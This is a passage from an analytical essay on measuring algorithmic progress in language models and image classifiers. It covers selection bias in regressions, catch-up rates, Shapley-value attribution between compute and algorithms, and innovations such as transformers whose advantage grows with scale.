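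Suppose that ln D grows by s a year across the sample. Among models from the same date, suppose that ε rises by r for each unit increase in ln D. Then ε equals r times the gap between ln D and its trend, plus noise. Substituting this into the equation, the regression's estimate of β comes out as β(1 + r) and its estimate of β_year as β_year − βrs. The estimated rate of progress is therefore

ĝ = (g − rs)/(1 + r)

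If developers with better algorithms use more data, r is positive and the regression underestimates algorithmic progress, because it attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data. If they use less data, r is negative and the regression overestimates algorithmic progress. This result assumes that datasets grew over time, that more data helps, that algorithms improved and that r is greater than −1.

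The correlation between hidden quality and dataset size could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with good engineers may have both a bigger dataset and better algorithms, but a company whose algorithms are already ahead may see no need to pay for more scale. In Whitfill's simulation, which uses the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's data, a true growth rate of 45% a year appears as 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and ln D is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to guess.

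Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual bias. The estimate of β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the regression. If selection explains the difference and β_year is right, the regression overstates the growth rate about ninefold.

Since the overstatement is in the growth rate, the correction divides the logarithm of the total gain by nine. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10.0, a ninth of that is 1.11, and e^1.11 is about 3. Nine years of better algorithms would then have been equivalent to a 3-fold increase in compute, not a 22,000-fold one, and the halving time would be more than five years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the earlier paper.

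Whitfill is probably right that there is selection bias, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is this large. First, the two exponents measure different things. The experimental figure, 0.37, is how fast the data penalty shrinks after subtracting E, the unpredictability of text, from the loss. Ho's team set E to zero, so the terms that shrink with scale also had to account for the part of the loss that never shrinks. With the refitted Chinchilla formula, training Gopher on 1% more data reduces its data penalty by 0.37% but its total loss by only 0.024%. An exponent fitted without E should therefore be far below 0.37 even without selection bias. Leaving out E also shrinks the yearly coefficient, so dividing it by 0.37 mixes two scales.

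Ho and colleagues doubt that leaving out E explains the gap, since their exponents hardly changed when they let the regression estimate it. But that regression estimated E to be zero for their main text collection, which can't be right, so this was a weak test. They think the gap more likely arises because most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes.

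The ninefold figure also corrects β and leaves β_year alone, although Whitfill's own formulas show that selection changes both. Rearranging the formula for ĝ gives

g = (1 + r)(ĝ + s) − s

Whitfill's simulation results imply that s is about 0.95, so datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. The 22,000-fold gain corresponds to a ĝ of 1.11. If selection had made β nine times too small, 1 + r would be 1/9 and g would be about −0.72. Algorithmic efficiency would then have roughly halved every year, which contradicts both common sense and the assumption that algorithms improved. By this calculation, selection could have shrunk β by a factor of at most 2.2 before the implied progress fell to zero. The calculation shares Whitfill's simplifications, so this limit is rough, but a factor of nine is far beyond it.

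*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a fairer comparison because it measures both slopes on the same capability scale. The ordinary regression gives a slope of about 0.12, and the average slope within the Llama families is 0.168. The regression's slope is lower, as it would be if developers with better algorithms used less compute, but the two slopes differ by a factor of 1.4 rather than 9. With only three families, even that difference could be due to chance.

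Finally, a gain of 3 is hard to reconcile with experiments in which the same researchers trained models using both old and new methods. Gundlach's team measured a joint gain of 5.9 or 7.9 from an LSTM to a modern transformer, on very small models and without any improvement in data. In computer vision, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI retrained image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold.

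The regression's estimate could still be too high or too low by a large factor. Its confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility, because resampling the same models reproduces the same selection. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or an "instrument", something that changes developers' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms. Good instruments are hard to find. For instance, a ban on chip exports would reduce some developers' compute but also push them to find more efficient algorithms.

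### Fixing the capability instead

A simpler method, which doesn't require estimating an exponent, is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute falls. Ho and colleagues used this method to check their regression. With the performance of two earlier language models as the levels, they got halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, longer than their main estimate but within its interval.

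The problem is that the result depends on the level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated halving times for different accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs:

| Accuracy | Halving time in months | Reduction in compute per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
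| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

Early methods could reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so better algorithms don't seem to save much. They might never reach a hard target, however much compute they used, so algorithms get almost all the credit for reaching it. Hard targets also have a short history, and annualizing a few months of data can produce an absurd rate.

The halving time at a given level also depends on how researchers collect the models. At AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, the table suggests a halving time of between seven and eight months, but Hernandez and Brown's retrained models gave 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred regression, which was like the one Ho's team later used, gave a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

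For language models, the highest estimates come from this method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) used models released from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. It fitted a separate line for each level of the index. The median line falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights the author chose by judgment, gives 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

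The slopes of the individual lines vary enormously. The line for a score of 20 falls 9-fold a year, the one for 25 falls 210-fold, and the one for 45, which is based on six models released within seven months, falls 30,000-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a similar check, with reductions ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold a year and a median of about 10-fold. The paper rates this check as less reliable than its main method and gives an example of how it can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that would be a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold.

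A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a lot of compute. When the author removed both models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overestimated progress, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training. Many also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The author forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

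These figures are compatible with a regression estimate of threefold a year because they measure what the post calls "catch-up", which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. The first model to reach a new level often takes a lot of compute. Later developers know that the level is achievable, may have read how to reach it, and can train small models on the first one's outputs. These advantages help the developer at the frontier less. A line through only the most efficient models also describes the best followers, while the regression by Ho's team describes the average model. The periods and measures differ too, since that regression used the loss of pretrained models up to 2023, while the newer estimates use benchmarks and include later stages of training.

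Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first comes from the regression by Ho's team. The second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the gain at fourfold a year. The third comes from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Prices depend on the cost of running a model, which can fall quickly even if training doesn't become more efficient. The three figures support the view that progress has been fast, but they don't all measure the same rate.

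Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers all this evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks severalfold progress a year is likely, because such different methods all give that result. Ho guesses tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

Which method to use depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know how soon smaller developers could afford to train a model with some dangerous capability needs the catch-up rate, including gains from distillation and copying, because those developers will use both. A company deciding whether its next frontier model needs more chips or more researchers has no stronger model to copy, so it needs to know how much algorithmic progress would improve the best model it can train. The catch-up rate would probably overstate that gain.

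## What does the Shapley value settle, and what does it leave open?

A fitted formula like the one from Ho and colleagues predicts the loss for any combination of date, parameters and data, including combinations that nobody trained. That fills in every cell of the table, but cases A and B showed that compute's share can depend on the order even when the table is complete. Researchers who want a single set of shares usually average over the orders. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way for the members of a team to divide their joint earnings.

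### Averaging over every order

Write v(S) for the outcome when the factors in the set S have their new values and all the others keep their old ones. With n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(factors before i, plus i) − v(factors before i)]

The sum runs over all n! orders in which the factors could arrive. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms and note that no other rule satisfies all of them:

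- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole change in the outcome.
- Linearity: if the outcome is a weighted sum of two other outcomes, each factor's contribution is the same weighted sum of its contributions to those two.
- Nullity: a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two factors get equal credit if adding either one always has the same effect.

In case B, compute adds 60.6% of the logarithmic gain if it comes first and 90.9% if it comes last, so its Shapley share is 75.7%. If the gain is measured in effective compute without the logarithm, the figures are 5% and 99.95%, and the Shapley share is 52.5%. Both answers satisfy the axioms. Because of linearity, multiplying the outcome by a constant leaves the shares unchanged, but taking a logarithm is not linear and can change them.

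Compute's 75.7% share includes half of its interaction with the algorithm. In base-10 logarithms, compute alone adds 2.00 and the algorithm alone adds 0.30. The remaining 1.00, a factor of ten, appears only when both are present. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) works through a formula with a term of this kind and shows that the Shapley value gives half of it to each of the two variables. Compute therefore gets 2.50 of the total 3.30.

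The Shapley value splits the extra tenfold gain equally between compute and algorithms because the gain disappears if either is missing. This equal split is a convention based on symmetry, not a measurement. It is sensible for paying two business partners, who both have a claim to fair treatment, but compute and algorithms have no such claim. Using it to attribute past progress therefore needs some other justification, such as the convenience of having one agreed rule.

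Averaging also hides how much the result depends on the order. The 52.5% is the average of two figures 95 points apart. With the gains Patel and Han measured at small scale, data's Shapley share on a log scale would be 72%, halfway between 52% and 92%. Anyone who has computed the average already has the range and could report both. Audoly and colleagues recommend the Shapley value, but they also praise an economic study that used a single order in its main text and showed the results for several others.

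### Counting the algorithm as two factors

Suppose the new algorithm in case B consists of an architecture and an optimizer. The architecture doubles effective compute on any budget, and the extra tenfold gain on the large budget requires both. The outcomes in case B don't change, but there are now three factors, and each gets a third of the extra gain.

| How the factors are listed | Compute | Architecture | Optimizer |
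| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm as one factor | 75.7% | 24.3% for both together | |
| Three separate factors | 70.7% | 19.2% | 10.1% |
| Three factors, with two grouped as "algorithm" | 75.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Compute's share falls from 75.7% to 70.7%, although nothing in the world has changed. With ten jointly necessary algorithmic components instead of two, it would be 63.3%. If compute were split instead, into more chips and longer training runs that are both necessary for the extra gain, its share would rise to 80.8%. So an analyst who knows a lot about algorithms and lists them in detail will tend to give them more credit.

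Economists have a partial remedy. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, used the Shapley value to build a general framework for dividing up measures of inequality. Audoly and colleagues describe the framework as treating each input to a formula as a player and the formula's result as what the players produce. They combine it with Guillermo Owen's extension for players who form groups, which uses only orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. In the example, this rules out the two orders in which compute arrives between the architecture and the optimizer. Compute again gets 75.7%, and the two algorithmic components get the remaining 24.3%, as in the last row of the table.

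With Owen values, the total for "algorithms" doesn't depend on how finely the analyst divides that group, but the analyst still has to choose the groups and what belongs in each. For example, whichever group includes Chinchilla's rule for balancing parameters and tokens also gets that rule's share of any interaction.

### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide up the progress in image classification. Their fitted formula predicts a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from its date, training compute and number of training images. For each pair of models, they changed the three inputs from the older model's values to the newer one's in all six orders and averaged the predicted gains in accuracy. These are five of their 11 pairs:

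| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | No increase |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | No increase |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 are networks from the mid-2010s, and BiT-L and ViT-e are later, much larger networks. Over all 11 pairs, algorithms get 25–71% of the credit and compute gets 29–50%. Data gets 12–28% in the nine pairs where the training set grew. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms were roughly as important as compute. That is a fair summary of the middle of the table, but the shares depend heavily on the choice of endpoints.

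They also conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. Because the formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year, this shift mostly reflects how quickly developers increased compute and data, and it doesn't show that invention slowed down. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to test the assumption.

As a check, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation with log-odds instead of accuracy. No share moved by more than 2.4 percentage points, so they call the results robust. This supports the averages, but it doesn't show that the order was unimportant. In the earlier example of a benchmark score rising from 10% to 99.6%, compute got 91% of the percentage-point gain if it came first and 34% if it came last. The average is 63%, close to the 60.6% that compute gets in log-odds in either order. Averaging can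 cancel most of the effect of changing the scale even when compute's share depends heavily on the order, and Erdil and Besiroglu's tables give only the averages.

### Language models: 19% or 42%?

Ho and colleagues used the same method for language models. They divided the predicted fall in perplexity among their four factors, two for scaling and two for efficiency. Data efficiency includes improvements in the text itself, because the regression can't tell better data from better use of data. Some of their results are:

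| From | To | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

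From the 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, scaling gets 81% and efficiency 19%. Across all their pairs, scaling gets roughly 60–95%.

The third row compares an LSTM with a transformer, but the 21% for efficiency reflects two years of average progress, not the transformer's own contribution. The formula's only inputs are the models' dates, sizes and data, so it includes the same two years of progress for any model from 2018. Using a separate version that included architecture, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They describe this as about 20% of the algorithmic gains over nine years, but that is a share of the logarithm of the gains, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in the table.

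The same paper also includes a calculation that gives algorithms a much larger share, 42%. Ho and colleagues multiply the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 by roughly million-fold growth in physical compute, which gives 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. On a log scale, algorithms account for 4.34 of the 10.34 orders of magnitude. They present this as a stylized picture and consider the Shapley results weak support for it, since both calculations attribute more progress to scaling than to algorithms. But the 42% share is more than twice the Shapley figure of 19%, for three main reasons.

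The Shapley value leaves open the choice of outcome scale. Effective compute is the product of effective parameters and effective data, so doubling either counts the same. With perplexity, the credit depends on how much each doubling improves predictions. In the fitted formula, nearly all the algorithmic progress comes from using data more efficiently. Data efficiency gets 34% of the combined credit for data and data efficiency, while parameter efficiency gets only 4% of the credit for parameters and parameter efficiency. Adding parameters gets nearly half the credit for the total improvement in perplexity.

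The endpoints also differ. The 42% comes from industry trends between 2014 and 2023, while the 19% comes from comparing the 2012 network with GPT-3, which was unusually large for its time. If the comparison starts with the 2018 transformer instead, efficiency's share falls to 7%.

Finally, the inputs are different. The Shapley calculation has four factors and uses each model's own parameters and tokens. The effective-compute calculation has two factors and takes the growth in compute from another study, which found that budgets doubled about every six months. Exactly nine years of such doublings would multiply compute by 260,000 rather than a million, and would raise algorithms' share to 44%. The three differences probably interact, so how much of the gap between 19% and 42% each one explains would depend on the order in which they were changed.

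Uncertainty about the fitted formula matters even more. Across the versions that Ho's team tried, the halving time ranged from about 2 to 22 months. With a million-fold increase in compute, that implies a log share for algorithms of between 20% and 73%. The Shapley shares are uncertain for the same reason, but the published tables give no margin of error for them. In the earlier example where compute and dates rose in lockstep, four formulas fitted the data perfectly. The effects add on the log scale used there, so the order makes no difference, yet the four formulas give algorithms 72%, 58%, 31% and 3% of the progress. Averaging over orders avoids an arbitrary choice of order, but it can't make up for missing data.

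### Three answers from one dataset

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They measured performance as the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, adjusted for guessing. They regressed this measure on the logarithm of training compute, with separate terms for three periods and for each major developer, and attributed whatever the regression couldn't explain to the individual model. With period and developer held fixed, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which slightly more than doubles the odds of a correct answer.

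Three calculations with this regression give compute very different shares:

| What is being divided | Compute's share |
| --- | --- |
| Variation in scores across all 809 models | 32% |
| Performance of the best model of 2022–23, Llama 2 70B | 77% |
| Performance of the best model of 2024–25, GPT-4.5 | 88% |
| Improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | About 115% |

Compute's 32% is its Shapley share of R², the proportion of the variation in scores that a regression explains. It is the average rise in R² from adding compute to the regression, taken over every order of adding the groups of variables. Period and developer together account for about 21%, and the other 47% is unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share is 45%.

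For the best models, Mertens and colleagues added up the regression's terms for each model and calculated compute's share of the total, which rose from 77% to 88%. These percentages depend on the zero point chosen for compute. The published coefficients reproduce them if the zero point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With a zero point of 10²¹ FLOP, they would be about 62% and 84%. Compute's share rises in both cases, but its level is partly a matter of convention.

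Measuring the change between the two models requires no zero point. The adjusted score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, or 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, progress shared by the whole field +0.7, developers' own methods +0.3 and model-specific effects −1.3. (The parts sum to 2.6 because of rounding.) Compute's share is above 100% because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date, while Llama 2 70B did better than predicted for Meta. Audoly and colleagues warn that shares can be misleading when some contributions are negative. Here it is clearer to say that, according to the regression, the growth in compute was more than enough to account for the improvement.

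That conclusion depends heavily on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the amount, and the figure of 10^27.6 FLOP is a guess from a website that tracks AI models. If the true amount were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would be 2.1 out of 2.5, or 84%. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any figures from that website, leaving DeepSeek-V3 as the best recent model. Scaling is still the largest contributor, at +1.5. But this check doesn't give a reliable percentage, because the published contributions sum to 1.2, the printed total is 2.5 and the two scores imply 1.8.

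The regression also assumes that the effects of compute and algorithms add in log-odds, so the last row of the table needs no averaging over orders. Mertens and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The estimated effect of ten times more compute was 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last. The difference was not statistically significant, but with a standard error of 0.19, the test could easily have missed a sizable interaction.

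Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the dataset has no information on the compute these models use while answering. Adding them back left the Shapley split of R² unchanged but made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on training compute.

### Why a share of variance is not a share of a cause

It would be a mistake to read the 32% as evidence that compute is responsible for about a third of what language models can do. Geneticists have long argued about the same mistake. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, responded to claims about the inheritance of IQ and other human traits.

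Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only makes mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Genes and environment are like the second pair, so nobody can say how many inches of a person's height come from each. Researchers therefore ask what proportion of the differences between people goes with differences in their genes. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with one whose answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in the population.

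The same applies to models. Suppose ten times more compute always adds 0.8 to the log-odds, a new algorithm always adds 0.7, and half of the models use the new algorithm, whatever their compute budget. If the base-10 logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of 2, compute explains 95% of the variance in log-odds. If the standard deviation is 0.5, compute explains 57%. If every developer has the same budget, compute explains none of it. Adding compute has the same effect in all three cases.

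The composition of the real sample matters in the same way. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard whose 770 entries include many modified versions of the same 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues give each version its base model's token count, so compute can't explain the differences between versions of the same model. If enthusiasts had uploaded twice as many versions, compute's share of the variance would probably have been lower, even though its effect would have been the same.

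A share of variance also doesn't predict what would happen if one source of variation disappeared. In a sample with equal numbers of models from the four cells of case B, the variance of the logarithm of effective compute is 1.79. If everyone then adopts the new algorithm, the variance rises to 2.25 even though algorithms no longer differ, because the new algorithm makes differences in compute matter more. Lewontin describes the same effect in organisms, where removing environmental differences can increase the total variation if genes matter a lot in the environment that remains.

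Lewontin makes one exception, for cases where the effects of genes and environment add. An analysis of variance can recover the effects in those cases, because a given change in environment does the same thing for every genotype. The effects in the example with 95%, 57% and nothing do add, so a regression on any of those samples in which both factors varied could estimate the 0.8 and the 0.7 correctly. Even then, only the effects carry over to another population, not the percentages of variance.

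A high share for one cause also doesn't limit how much the other could change the outcome. Lewontin points out that a trait can be completely heritable in one population and still change entirely when the environment changes, as with inherited metabolic disorders that doctors can treat. Similarly, compute could explain all the variation among models that share an algorithm, and a better algorithm could still improve every one of them. Shen and Feldman review this argument in *Diversity and its causes* (2022) and consider it still valid. The philosopher Northcott extends it, arguing that the analysis of variance is generally a poor measure of causal strength.

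### Orders that could not have happened

Shapley's rule counts every order equally, including those in which the compute of 2021 arrives before any algorithm later than 2012. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) raises a similar problem with using Shapley values to explain a classifier's decisions. In the original theory, any group of players can form. The paper argues that some groups should not count when the players are facts about the world, and that including them can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones.

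For AI progress, this objection is weaker when a combination simply never occurred in history. Nobody in 2012 could have trained a recurrent network with GPT-3's budget, but someone could do so today, and the result would legitimately measure what the old method can do. The objection is stronger when a combination makes no sense. Rotary encoding gives a transformer information about the order of words. A 2012 recurrent network already reads words in order and has no attention layers to apply the encoding to, so it isn't clear what adding rotary encoding first is supposed to measure.

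Frye and colleagues deal with impossible orders by giving up symmetry. Their asymmetric Shapley values let the analyst give some orders more weight than others, and some no weight at all. The other three axioms still hold, so the shares add up to 100%. If one factor causes another, the analyst can allow only orders in which the cause comes before its effect, which favors root causes, or only orders in which it comes after, which favors immediate causes. Without any causal knowledge, every order gets the same weight, which gives the ordinary Shapley value.

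They tested this on a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race can influence education, marital status and occupation, but not the other way around, so they kept only the orders that put those four features ahead of the other eight, which is one in every 495. Sex made a fairly small contribution under the ordinary Shapley value but the largest under the asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy, because a person's sex helps predict their marital status, occupation and working hours.

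The method requires the user to specify at least part of the causal order, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for these calculations. For a related method, causal Shapley values, the user must also state which groups of factors may share a hidden common cause. The software can't determine from the data whether larger budgets led to better algorithms.

Making compute the root cause doesn't necessarily raise its share. In case B, putting compute first gives it 60.6% of the logarithmic gain, less than the 75.7% it gets from the ordinary average, because "compute alone" means a large budget with the old algorithm. In the census study, however, knowing a person's sex changes the probabilities of different jobs and marital statuses. In the equivalent calculation for AI, "compute alone" would include any algorithms that the extra compute led researchers to adopt. If a hundredfold budget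 always led to the new algorithm, the outcome with "compute alone" would be 2,000, and compute would get 100% of the credit.

Changing the causal assumption can therefore move compute's share from 60.6% to 100%, even though the four measurements stay the same. Gundlach and colleagues lean towards a larger role for compute. They suggest that what looks like steady algorithmic progress may reflect the steady growth of compute budgets, at about 4.1-fold a year.

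### Combinations nobody has trained

Three factors give eight combinations, two of which are the models at the start and end of the history. A formula has to predict performance for the other six. With the four factors Ho's team uses, it has to do so for 14 of 16. These combinations are often far from any model in the data. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula can return an accuracy for a model with a huge number of training images and very little compute, even though processing each image requires some compute.

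Frye and colleagues describe the same difficulty in explaining a model's predictions. The usual way to leave out a feature is to replace it with values from other people in the data, which can produce a person who has never married but is listed as a husband. The training data contains no such people, so the network's output for them means little. Frye and colleagues propose filling in the missing features only with values that are plausible given the known ones.

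For AI history, this would avoid imaginary models, but it could credit a factor that had no effect. Suppose compute and algorithms had risen exactly in lockstep. Knowing a model's compute would then reveal how advanced its algorithms were, and vice versa, so either alone would predict the whole improvement. The Shapley value would give each factor 50%, even if one of them had contributed nothing. The census study shows a milder version of this problem, since the network depended more on marital status than on the closely related "relationship" feature, but the two got equal credit once the calculation accounted for their correlation.

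*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that the game behind Shapley explanations usually doesn't match their intended use, and recommends them only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The measured effect of replacing one old component with a new one does have a clear interpretation, but someone has to train the models to measure it. Patel and Han trained such models for data and model recipes, but only at budgets small enough that they could train dozens of outdated combinations.

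## What changes when an innovation is worth more at larger scale?

Patel and Han found gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from models on budgets of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Those gains would apply to a run a thousand times larger only if the improvements multiplied effective compute by the same factor at every scale. But in case B, the new algorithm was worth a factor of 2 on the small budget and 20 on the large one. An innovation is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute, as the transformer's appears to.

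### How transformers pulled away from LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on web text in passages of 128 tokens. They gave each model 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual amount, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They then subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove. What remains is the reducible loss. For each architecture, they took the best results at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward and fitted a power law:

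LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Modern transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Increasing compute tenfold removes 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the transformer's. This difference compounds, so the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated a ratio of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

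Even the figure of 29 probably involves some extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the fitted curve gives a reducible loss of 2.9 at that compute. To reach 2.5 on the same curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly eight times as much.

Other innovations seem to be worth about the same factor at every scale tested. The curves for the modern transformer and the Retro Transformer, which lacks four later components, had nearly the same slope, and so did the curves for Adam and SGD.

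Earlier evidence on whether a new architecture can change the exponent is mixed. Gundlach's team cites a 2021 speech-modeling study by Droppo and Elibol in which transformers also improved faster than LSTMs. The team also cites two studies that found little difference in exponents between architectures or optimizers.

### One pair of curves, two gains

The fitted curves turn the compute-equivalent gain into a function of compute. Write the reducible loss as a·C^−p for the LSTM and b·C^−q for the transformer. If the LSTM has a budget of C, the transformer matches it with a smaller budget C_T, where b·C_T^−q = a·C^−p. Solving for C_T gives

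gain with the LSTM's budget fixed = C/C_T = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If the transformer has the budget of C instead, the LSTM needs a larger budget C_L, where a·C_L^−p = b·C^−q, and

gain with the transformer's budget fixed = C_L/C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and both formulas give the same constant. With the fitted exponents, the gain grows as C^0.28 if the LSTM's budget is fixed and as C^0.39 if the transformer's is. The table applies both formulas at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach's team uses as the 2023 budget:

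| Budget held fixed | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Reducible loss of both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM's | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.31 | about 365 |
| Transformer's | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.76 | about 3,600 |

These figures are only illustrative because the coefficients are rounded. At the reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5, the same coefficients give gains of 6.8 and 25 rather than the published 7.9 and 29.

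Economists face the same choice when they measure inflation. An old-basket index tracks the cost of what people used to buy, and a new-basket index tracks the cost of what they buy now. Here, the basket is a level of performance. The 365 is the saving on a loss that a huge LSTM could have reached, and the 3,600 is the saving on the lower loss that a transformer reaches with the same budget. Neither figure is wrong, and economists sometimes take the geometric mean of the two indices. Here that would be about 1,150, but nobody would observe that gain in an experiment.

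Researchers don't all use the same convention. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 definition fixes the new method's budget, while the formal definition from Gundlach's team fixes the old method's. Two researchers who agree on both curves could therefore publish gains that differ tenfold.

Log shares are less sensitive to this choice, but they still depend on the order in which compute and the new architecture are added. Suppose the history starts with an LSTM trained on 10¹⁷ FLOP and ends with a transformer trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Compute gets 59% of the logarithmic gain if it is added first and 82% if it is added last. This is case B with fitted curves instead of invented numbers. The shares are the same whether effective compute is counted in LSTM FLOP or transformer FLOP, because the logarithm of either is a linear function of the logarithm of the reducible loss.

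### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

An innovation can also become more valuable with scale because the old practice gets worse. Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, while Hoffmann's team found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. Later studies traced the disagreement to Kaplan's experiments, which used small models, left the embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers) out of the parameter count, and warmed up the learning rate for as long in short runs as in long ones.

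Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, following Kaplan's rule becomes more wasteful as compute (C) grows. Suppose that the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules agree at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that under Kaplan's rule parameters then grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27.

| Training compute | Tokens per parameter, Chinchilla | Tokens per parameter, Kaplan | Gain from switching to Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
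| 10²⁰ FLOP | 23 | 23 | 1.0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 20 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 | 0.33 | 3.8 |

The gains in the table are for a fixed Kaplan-style budget. An experiment comparing the two rules would find no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ FLOP Kaplan's rule produces a very large model trained on far too little text.

Gundlach and colleagues' own formula gives a gain of 3.7 at the 2023 budget, and of less than 10 over much of the range developers now use. The illustration gives only about 1.5 at that budget, presumably because it uses different constants and a different point of agreement. Developers may also not have followed Kaplan's rule closely. The refitted formula gave Gopher a gain of 2 from better balancing, although Gopher's budget was about 40 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many of the historical models followed, so the 3.7 is the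 gain developers would have had if they had switched from one rule to the other.

### Reconstructing the gains up to 2023

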